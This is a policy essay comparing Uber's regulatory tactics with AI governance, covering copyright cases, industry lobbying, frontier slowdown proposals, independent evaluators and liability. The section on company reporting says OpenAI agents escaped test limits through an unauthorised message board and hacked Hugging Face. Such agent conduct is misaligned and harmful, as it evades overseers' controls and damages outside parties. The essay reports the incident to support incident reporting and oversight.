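Uber began fairly cautiously. Kang recounts in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) that its first drivers were registered limousine drivers who took bookings through an app when they weren't busy. When rivals began letting unregistered drivers use their own cars, Uber lobbied local governments to prosecute them. Then, in 2012, it launched a similar service, UberX.

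Uber had now tried three strategies. Selling taxi-like rides under limousine rules was close to regulatory arbitrage, because it left the rules unchanged. Asking officials to prosecute a rival was ordinary lobbying. UberX was regulatory entrepreneurship, because it could survive in most cities only if they changed their taxi rules or stopped enforcing them. Barry and Pollman point out that a reliable promise not to enforce a law is as good for a company as repeal.

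Uber argued that taxi laws didn't cover a company that only put drivers in touch with passengers. New technology makes this kind of argument easier, because the officials who wrote the law can't have had the technology in mind. The argument doesn't have to be right to be useful, as long as it lets the company keep operating while officials decide what to do.

Uber used the time to grow. It usually kept 20% of each fare, but in San Francisco and Los Angeles it cut fares by 25% without cutting drivers' pay. On what had been a $10 ride, the passenger now paid $7.50 and the driver still got $8, so Uber lost 50 cents. Taking that loss made sense because it helped Uber become what journalists called "too big to ban". Every new passenger was also someone who would complain if the city banned the service.

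In Miami-Dade County, Florida, passengers had to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead and pay a high minimum fare. Uber put more than 10,000 drivers on the road anyway. According to Hughes's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, Uber and Lyft together paid about $4 million in fines there, which is less than $400 for each Uber driver. In January 2016 the chair of the county commission, a former taxi driver, proposed a law that Uber said would drive it out of the county. Uber emailed its customers asking them to write to their commissioners. Within days the chair withdrew the proposal, and an ordinance that Uber supported passed its first vote 10–2.

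Companies that mobilize their users can also mislead them. In 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio of New York wanted to limit Uber's growth, Uber added a button to its app that supposedly showed service under his plan. It consistently displayed a 25-minute wait and then directed users to a petition. City Hall received over 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

### When these tactics work

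To change the law by acting first, a company has to be able to add users quickly, reach them easily and appeal to many kinds of people. An advertising agency can't grow that quickly because it does custom work for every client. Uber could, and it also knew where its passengers lived, so it could direct each passenger's complaint to the right politician. Wealthy passengers helped because American policy is more likely to change when high earners want it to. Drivers who needed the income gave Uber's campaign a sympathetic public face.

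Whether this strategy works depends on the law as much as on the business. If the only penalty is a small fine, a company can treat it as an expense. But in some states running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, and payment start-ups have been more careful. Barry and Pollman also think companies do best when they challenge state and local laws, and when they fight through politics rather than in court. Local campaigns cost less, and a company can choose where to start. When Portland, Oregon, resisted, Uber opened in the surrounding suburbs and told residents of the city what they were missing.

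Judges are harder to pressure, especially federal judges, who hold office for life, so popularity helps a company much less in court. The music-sharing service Napster and the television-streaming service Aereo were both popular, but went bankrupt after losing copyright cases in federal court. Acting first can still work, as it did for makers of video recorders, who won a similar case in the Supreme Court in 1984.

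These tactics can remove bad laws that ordinary politics leaves in place. New York had about 12,000 taxi medallions (the permits a cab needs) and added only about 1,000 in 75 years. Each passenger lost too little from the shortage to spend months fighting it, while medallion owners would fight hard to protect a permit worth more than $1 million in 2013. Uber put almost 12,000 more cars on the streets in four years, and by 2016 a medallion sold for less than $200,000.

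But a company that changes a law for itself has no reason to fix it for anyone else. Tesla wanted to sell cars directly to customers, which many states banned to protect dealers. In 2015, New Jersey's legislature allowed direct sales, but only if the manufacturer made zero-emission cars and was licensed by the state before 2014, which in practice meant Tesla. Uber often pushed for lower insurance requirements and weaker background checks while opening up the taxi market. Passengers may have wanted more cars and stricter checks, but Uber didn't campaign for both.

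### Is it wrong to break the law first?

Hughes argues that in a democracy, it is usually wrong for a business to break the law to compete. Every business relies on the law to protect its property. But the law also decides how owners may use their property to compete, so a hotel owner has a right not to face competitors who break the rules. A landlord who illegally turns apartments into Airbnb rentals violates that right while expecting everyone else to respect the landlord's property rights. Hughes thinks this is unfair in the same way that theft is.

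Hughes argues that even if the landlord thinks the rule is bad, breaking it to change it takes away other people's say. A city can't easily find illegal rentals in a large apartment building, so the rule works only if most people choose to obey it. If a tenth of them refuse, they can make the rule useless even if the other nine-tenths support it.

Hughes therefore thinks a company must obey a business regulation when the company relies on large or complicated property rights, well-informed people can reasonably defend the regulation, and the company can get a hearing in the political process, even if that process is flawed. Nobody has to obey a racial segregation law, because it has no reasonable defence. Hughes says the same of a far less serious French rule, which made drivers for companies like Uber return to base between rides unless they had another booking, apparently just to protect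 taxis. A company could also ignore regulations that officials had sold to the highest bidder.

Kang thinks this kind of lawbreaking can make regulation more democratic. Taxi rules were old and often favored taxi owners, and few voters thought about them. People couldn't judge ride-sharing until somebody offered it and they tried it. Elected officials then had to take their opinions into account, a result Kang calls a "quasi-referendum".

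The public can also side against the company. In 2016, Austin residents voted 56% to 44% against the rules Uber and Lyft wanted, and the companies left. Electric scooter companies copied Uber's tactics but annoyed people by leaving scooters all over the sidewalks, and cities restricted them without much backlash. Airbnb lost support in New York as residents blamed it for higher rents and noisy tourists, and the city began strictly enforcing its limits on short-term rentals.

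Kang accepts that the argument works only when the government enforces the rule. A competitor with the right to sue doesn't care how popular the company is. Austin is another problem for the argument, because the Texas legislature later overrode the city's rules and gave the companies what they wanted. A referendum means less if the losing side can get another legislature to cancel the result. Uber also built a system, known as Greyball, that hid its cars from government officials on the app, which makes it hard to describe the company as inviting public scrutiny.

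The best reply to Hughes is that almost any regulation has some reasonable defender. People could argue in good faith that taxi medallions limited traffic or protected drivers' incomes, so a company that followed Hughes's advice might have had to lobby for decades. Big carmakers tried several times to weaken the laws protecting dealers and mostly failed. But lobbying sometimes works quickly. Federal Express began pushing hard to deregulate air cargo in 1976 and succeeded in 1977, with help from a rival that changed sides and a sympathetic regulator.

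Philadelphia is a harder case. Uber started UberX there in 2014, when it could argue in good faith that the taxi rules didn't apply. A court ruled in 2015 that they did, but Uber carried on until the state changed the law in 2016. Hughes thinks starting may have been acceptable but continuing wasn't, because Uber could have petitioned the legislature. Hughes takes the change in the law as evidence that legislators would have listened earlier, but this is weak evidence because by then Uber had the support of two years' worth of passengers. Hughes still seems right that Uber shouldn't have continued after the ruling, since Kang's argument is strongest while the law is unclear and the ruling had made it clear.

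### Training AI on copyrighted work

AI companies acted first on copyright by copying enormous amounts of writing to train their models before courts had decided whether this was legal. Their main defence is *fair use*, which allows some copying without permission. Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta among the companies relying on this defence.

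ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, used material derived from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, to train a legal search tool. The dispute concerned headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors add to court opinions. In February 2025 a judge ruled that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of them, according to the ABA Journal. A federal appeals court agreed in September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the appeals court's decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

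ROSS told the appeals court that fair use for AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). Uber made a similar argument to city councils when it said people had come to depend on it. The judges weren't persuaded by ROSS's argument. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which ROSS had used Westlaw's headnotes for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), thinks the court misapplied *merger*, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways.

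The appeals court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, though one said such copying would often be illegal. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

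Most of the conditions that helped Uber are missing from these disputes.

| | Uber and taxi rules | AI training and copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the rule | Mostly city and state officials | Mostly copyright owners, by suing |
| Who decides | Mostly elected politicians | Mostly federal judges |
| What users notice | Longer waits and higher fares | Usually nothing |
| Possible cost of losing | Often modest fines | Up to billions of dollars |

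Like Uber, AI companies can grow while a legal dispute drags on. The ROSS case began in 2020, and its appeal took until 2026. The delay didn't save ROSS, which had already closed, but a company that grows fast enough in that time can afford to pay for what it did. Anthropic's settlement dealt with its past conduct and left the law unchanged, so it is better evidence that a rich company can survive breaking a rule than that it can change one.

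### Money instead of users

AI companies have also spent heavily on elections. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was starting with more than $100 million. The group favours one national AI policy over separate state laws. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state politicians friendly to the industry. The same month, Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stricter AI rules.

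This spending is much closer to ordinary lobbying than to what Uber did. Uber's passengers knew what they would lose and told their politicians. A voter who sees an advertisement paid for by an AI company may never have used the company's product, and the advertisement may not mention AI. Kang's defence doesn't cover this spending, because money can change how a legislator votes without anyone learning what the public thinks of a rule.

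The spending will also have more effect in some races than in others. Barry and Pollman note that candidates and groups spent about $7 billion on the 2012 federal elections, so $100 million would make little difference in a national campaign of that size, but it could easily decide a few primaries. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. Even if such a campaign fails, other legislators can see that sponsoring a similar bill might make them targets too.

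### When companies ask for stricter rules

Some people in the industry want tougher laws. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

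*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with proposals for legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

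Sacks could be right about who benefits even if Amodei is right about the danger. Political scientists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported limits on liquor sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because legal sellers competed with them. The bootleggers' profits are not evidence for or against the Baptists' view.

Suppose a rule requiring testing and evaluators costs each developer $30 million a year. A company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it to comply, and a company with $60 million would spend half. The rule might prevent a disaster and also remove the large company's smaller rivals. If the rule exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the small company pays nothing, but it knows that reaching $500 million will cost it 6% of its revenue.

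The waiting period is less obviously good for the leading company. If a rival is six months behind and only the leader has to wait 90 days, the lead shrinks to about three months. If the rival must also wait when it reaches the same point, the gap stays at six months. In neither case does the rule delay the rival more than the leader. But the leading companies might all save money if they could all improve their models more slowly, and their customers would then get worse products.

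Chatbot subscribers raised roughly this worry when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they claim the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

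American courts generally let competitors campaign together for a law, even one that would help them at others' expense, but are much less tolerant of private agreements between competitors to hold back their products. The subscribers therefore probably need evidence of an actual agreement, since it isn't enough that several executives publicly wanted the same thing. If the case makes companies nervous about cooperating voluntarily, they may have even more reason to ask Congress for a rule.

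A good way to spot favouritism is to look for a provision that does nothing for the law's stated purpose. New Jersey had no environmental reason to treat electric carmakers differently according to whether it had licensed them before 2014. A marijuana initiative in Ohio, which voters rejected, would have legalised commercial growing only at ten sites that belonged to its backers. Amodei's proposals, as outlined, contain nothing as blatant, and the power to block training could stop Anthropic's own models. A bill could still favour Anthropic if it exempted models already on the market or let established developers choose the evaluators.

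It would also help to know whether Anthropic would support a version that cost it more and its smaller rivals less. Support from people with nothing to gain should count for more than support from executives. The employees' letter is somewhat better evidence than a company statement, though many AI employees own shares in their employers. Once a law was in force, researchers could check whether evaluators were finding dangers that developers then fixed, and whether new companies were still entering the market. If evaluators found little and new companies stopped entering, Sacks's charge would look much stronger.

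### When the risk is a catastrophe

Barry and Pollman's own theory explains why these tactics are unsuitable for catastrophic risks. They usually treat popular support as a good sign that a change in the law is worth making, but they give an example where it isn't. A town considers relaxing its limits on water pollution, which the river would carry to other cities. A local company could win plenty of support in the town even if the change did far more harm than good, because most of the people it would hurt live downstream. Similarly, an AI model that might help someone start an epidemic endangers nearly everyone, and most of those people live outside any one place where a company might win support for changing the law.

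Popular support is also a weak guide when people have poor information. Uber's passengers could tell whether the car came quickly, and New Yorkers could see what was happening to their rents. But people learn almost nothing from everyday use of a chatbot about whether it could help a terrorist make a pathogen, so the public would have little evidence to use in Kang's quasi-referendum until after a disaster.

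This gets worse when a company grows too big to ban. Suppose a developer releases a model without adequate tests, and a year later evaluators discover that it gives dangerous help with biological weapons. By then hospitals, schools and millions of workers may depend on it. The government would have good reason to withdraw the model, but doing so would be much more unpopular than it would have been at release.

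Hughes's argument, by contrast, gets stronger. A hotel owner who loses business to illegal rentals can at least complain to the city council. People in other countries could die in an epidemic that a developer's model helped to cause, but they have no vote where the developer is based and usually no practical way to get a hearing there. A company's users can accept risks for themselves, but they can't consent for people abroad, however many users there are.

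## What regulators and innovators must each do

People outside a trial can't consent to its risks, so regulators have to limit those risks. Companies have to supply the evidence regulators need and be able to pay for any harm. Most of this is ordinary good practice, but it is hard to achieve with frontier models because developers hold most of the evidence and a disaster could cost more than any of them could pay.

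### Decide in advance what counts as success

Before a trial begins, the regulator should state the trial's goal and how it will measure the result. Otherwise the company can pick whichever measure makes it look good. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that there are many incompatible statistical measures of bias and suggests that a government could choose one and set a limit.

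Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a hiring tool selects exactly the 60 men and 40 women who are qualified. The tool passes a test that compares error rates, because it made no errors. But it selected women at two-thirds the rate of men, so it may fail a test that compares selection rates. If the state hasn't chosen a test, the company will report the first result, its critics will report the second, and the trial won't settle whether the tool is fair.

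The goal also needs a baseline. Hadfield suggests comparing self-driving cars with human drivers, and asking whether an AI model makes a terrorist's biological weapon more likely than existing tools do. A baseline keeps regulators from demanding perfection and companies from calling a product safe when the old way was safer.

A trial should have an end date too, because a temporary exemption can easily become permanent once customers depend on it. *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, warns that regulation is hard to change. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

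The default at the end date should depend on what the trial changed. A protection that the trial relaxed should return unless legislators decide otherwise, while a protection it added against catastrophe should stay until replaced by a vote. The company should also explain at the start how its customers would manage without the product. A medical chatbot company might arrange for a clinic to take over its patients, so the regulator could end the trial without abandoning them.

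### Let regulators see for themselves

A regulator without technical staff has to accept the company's interpretation of the evidence. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI doing AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its questions and people's difficulty in answering accurately. An official who knew nothing about such surveys might have accepted the result.

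Governments struggle to hire such experts because private companies can pay many times as much. According to *Radical Optionality*, Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as the United States gives its counterpart. The paper suggests a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. The corps seems sensible, but many of its members would work for the companies they had to judge, so the government would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

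Regulators also need data directly from the company. Hadfield gives the example of a chatbot that might encourage users to harm themselves. An outside auditor can send it test questions, but can't find out how often real users ask such questions or easily tell whether the company has changed the chatbot since the test.

Hadfield's remedy for frontier models is a national register, first proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in July 2023. A developer would have to disclose its model's size and training data, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. It wouldn't have to meet any safety standard, but it would face penalties for fraud or omissions. The original threshold was just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. The three chose it because governments knew so little about larger models, without assuming that danger began there.

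The disclosures would be confidential, like tax returns, so developers could reveal trade secrets to the government without revealing them to rivals. Winter and Bullock want both confidential reports and publication, because outside researchers can spot things that officials miss. They also think the reporting would be a very small burden. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department once every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but didn't object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

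### Keep a way to stop

Hadfield would make commercial buyers check that a model is registered, much as employers must check that a new worker has the right to work. If the government suspended a model's registration, law-abiding buyers would have to stop using it. Their software might check the register every time it used the model. Foreign developers would also have to register or lose those buyers.

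This would work well for a model that companies rent over the internet, but it wouldn't stop someone who had stolen a copy, and it might not stop the developer's own staff. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of a model it has downloaded and runs itself.

A company must therefore be both willing and able to stop when told. If it has published a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can withdraw its service immediately, but everyone who downloaded the weights can keep using the model. A trial that depends on a power to stop shouldn't include publishing the weights.

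AI agents, which can plan and act on a general instruction with little supervision, raise a different problem. Hadfield cites a test by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things online. If such an agent ordered 5,000 lamps from a factory and never paid for them, the factory would have to find out whom to sue.

Hadfield proposes registering AI agents, much as companies already register a name and an address for legal papers, so that a court can trace each agent to a responsible person or business. If legislators ever let people sue agents directly, the agents would need assets or insurance of their own. The law could also require anyone who does business with an agent to check its registration, so revoking the registration would quickly make the agent much less useful.

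Officials can abuse the power to order a suspension. Winter and Bullock deliberately don't recommend broader emergency powers, partly because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They think the government was punishing the company for its position in a contract negotiation. A law would be safer if it specified what officials must find before ordering a suspension, required them to publish their reasons and let a court review the decision within days.

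### Prepare before the danger is clear

*Radical Optionality* mainly argues that governments should prepare to regulate AI before they know which rules they will need. It takes years to recruit experts, build secure systems for sharing information and learn to test models, so governments that wait until the danger is obvious will probably be too late. Most of this preparation would be useful whether AI turned out to be safer or more dangerous than people expect.

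Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on regulatory entrepreneurship, because even a programme with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth the money if it had a 5% chance of making the arrival of transformative AI go better. This goes too far. If a testing agency costs $200 million a year and each year has a 5% chance of preventing a $100 billion loss, it is worth 25 times what it costs. If the chance is 0.1%, it is worth only half its cost. Supporters of almost any programme can claim it has a 5% chance of helping, and a government has only so many experts to assign.

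Some people worry that officials with more power to regulate will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise them, and that the powers to hire experts and collect reports are not easily abused. That is fairly convincing, but officials with only those powers might discover a danger and have no authority to act on it. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so they could wait a long time for one that gives them that authority.

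The "if-then commitments" that Winter and Bullock mention could help. These rules take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, Congress could decide now that a developer must suspend a model if independent testers get meaningful help with a biological weapon from it. Legislators would make the decision calmly, and companies would know what to expect.

The agency would need some freedom to update the rule's definitions. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after legislators passed it in 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run for the model it was built on apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature.

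### Tell other jurisdictions what failed

Suppose 20 states each test the same useless rule, and each trial has a 5% chance of making it look effective by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one trial will seem to succeed. If states publish only their successes, other states may copy the rule without hearing about the trials in which it failed. States should therefore announce each trial before it starts and publish the result whatever it is.

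Sharing detailed results also lets states learn faster. By the rule of three, a state that sees no serious harm in 300 uses of a product can rule out only rates above about 1 in 100. If five such states count harm the same way and pool their results, they can rule out rates above about 1 in 500. Britain's AI Security Institute already shares results from tests of unreleased frontier models with its American counterpart, according to *Radical Optionality*.

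Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish their verdicts and as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders could then check an evaluator's reasoning, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Rival developers could also learn which safety methods worked. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that some evidence must stay secret. For example, a tester who finds a way to get a model to help with a pathogen should not publish it.

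### What companies must report

Companies should report near misses as well as accidents that hurt someone, because regulators will see very few disasters to learn from. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. That September, the chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote to ask the British government what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, 2026).

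Companies also shouldn't decide for themselves which models need outside testing, because a developer that wrongly judges a dangerous model to be safe may not have it tested at all. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists this issue among its possible questions for the companies, along with mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and of evidence that people may be losing control of them.

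A company that accepts outside testing should also give up any right to veto or redact the testers' report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but if it had vetoed a critical review, the public might never have known that the review existed.

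### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR later got much better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also said evaluators need expertise and independence and shouldn't own shares in the companies they evaluate.

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had caused most of the increase. Regulators need to know this because faster progress leaves them less time to respond.

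The public evidence leaves a lot of room for disagreement about how much AI progress has sped up. METR estimated from Anthropic's own index of benchmark results that the company's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. Anyone deciding between these estimates would want to see the other evidence METR had seen.

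But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow research down. This material would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

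Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI could make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors, and outsiders can't tell how many were needed for safety.

A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the information was highly commercially sensitive, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that Anthropic could have good reason not to publish something and still share it confidentially with Parliament. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

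Byrne is right about that distinction. Anthropic may doubt that a committee of politicians can keep technical secrets, but its stated reason gives it little ground to refuse a regulator with secure systems. Britain also has limited power over an American company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

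Without legal rights, even a well-placed evaluator depends on the company's goodwill. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

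METR and Anthropic also disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. A government that wanted to base a rule on that threshold would need the hidden evidence to decide who was right.

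METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. Every evaluator should have at least this right. A law could go further by letting a government expert read the full report and state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions.

### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Making companies pay for harm gives them a reason to prevent it, and compulsory insurance helps ensure that victims are compensated. Insurers can also charge careless companies more. Liability and insurance work best when accidents are fairly common and a company or its insurer can pay for each one.

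Suppose a frontier developer could pay at most $200 billion. Its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic that does $10 trillion of damage, and a $1 billion safeguard would halve that chance.

| | Expected loss without the safeguard | Expected loss with it | Benefit of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Developer | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |

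The safeguard's benefit to society is five times what it costs, but its benefit to the developer is only a tenth of what it costs. This is because the developer goes bankrupt once the damage passes $200 billion and pays nothing for any further damage.

Insurance could close this gap only if the developer and its insurer could together pay more than $2 trillion, because only then would halving the risk save them more than the safeguard costs. No insurance company could pay that much. Insurers can cover thousands of houses because the houses rarely all burn down in the same year, but a single epidemic could produce all the claims at once. Insurers also have no past cases to base a price on. If they charge every developer the same premium, a developer with insurance may take even less care than one without it.

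Governments therefore need to restrict catastrophic risks directly. Insurance is still useful for smaller harms, and it can help a regulator decide how big a trial should be. Suppose a medical chatbot company has $50 million of cover and each serious injury costs $2 million, so it can pay for 25 injuries. If a faulty update could seriously injure 1 patient in 1,000 before anyone noticed, the trial should have no more than 25,000 patients.

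### Two trials, clause by clause

The table applies these conditions to two hypothetical trials. In the first, a state lets a chatbot give medical advice without a doctor checking each answer. In the second, several countries have agreed on a minimum rule for frontier models that might help someone make a biological weapon.

| Clause | Medical chatbot in one state | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
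| Goal | Dangerous advice in at most 1 in 5,000 conversations | No meaningful help beyond what people can get without AI |
| Measure | Independent doctors read 30,000 conversations chosen at random | Independent experts attack the model before anyone else uses it, including the developer's other staff |
| Data for the regulator | All conversations, every change to the software, and injury reports from hospitals | The model itself, all the developer's test results, and its security records |
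| Incident reports | Any serious injury, within a day | Any dangerous answer, theft or loss of control, within a day |
| Means to pay | $50 million of insurance and at most 25,000 patients | Insurance for smaller harms only |
| **What may vary between jurisdictions** | Almost everything, including the limit on dangerous advice | Who does the testing, how they do it, who pays them, and any stricter rules |
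| **What must be common** | Definitions of dangerous advice and serious injury, so that states can compare results | The goal, testing before any other use, incident reports, and protection against theft |
| **Who can stop it** | The state's health regulator | The regulator where the developer is based, while any member country can impose a 30-day pause |
| **What result ends the trial** | 11 dangerous answers in the sample | One confirmed case of meaningful help |
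| Expiry | The old rule returns after 12 months unless the state changes the law | Approval lapses whenever the developer substantially changes the model, but the rule stays until members replace it |
| Publication | All results, with patients' names removed | The verdict and any evidence that is safe to publish, while member governments receive the rest |

If the chatbot gave dangerous advice at exactly the permitted rate, the doctors would expect to find six cases in 30,000 conversations. They would find 11 or more only about 4% of the time, so 11 cases would be good evidence that the chatbot is too dangerous. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice at five times the permitted rate would typically reach 11 cases after about 11,000 conversations, so the state could end the trial early.

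To be about 95% confident that the chatbot meets the goal, the doctors could find no more than one dangerous answer. If they found between two and ten, the result would be unclear, and the state should let the old rule return or approve a new trial. At five minutes per conversation, the doctors would need 2,500 hours, which is expensive but possible for a product that might serve a whole state. They could still miss a problem that a patient never mentioned, so the regulator also needs injury reports from hospitals.

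Even one failure is unacceptable in the frontier model, because an attacker who finds it can repeat it. If the model gives a tester meaningful help with a weapon, the developer has to withdraw the model, fix it and let the testers start again.

The 30-day pause is a compromise between letting the most permissive country decide for everyone and letting the most cautious one do so. With many members, false alarms could be common, but each would deprive people of the model for at most a month, which is usually a small loss compared with an epidemic. To keep the model off the market longer, the country that raised the alarm would have to show the other members its evidence and win a majority vote.
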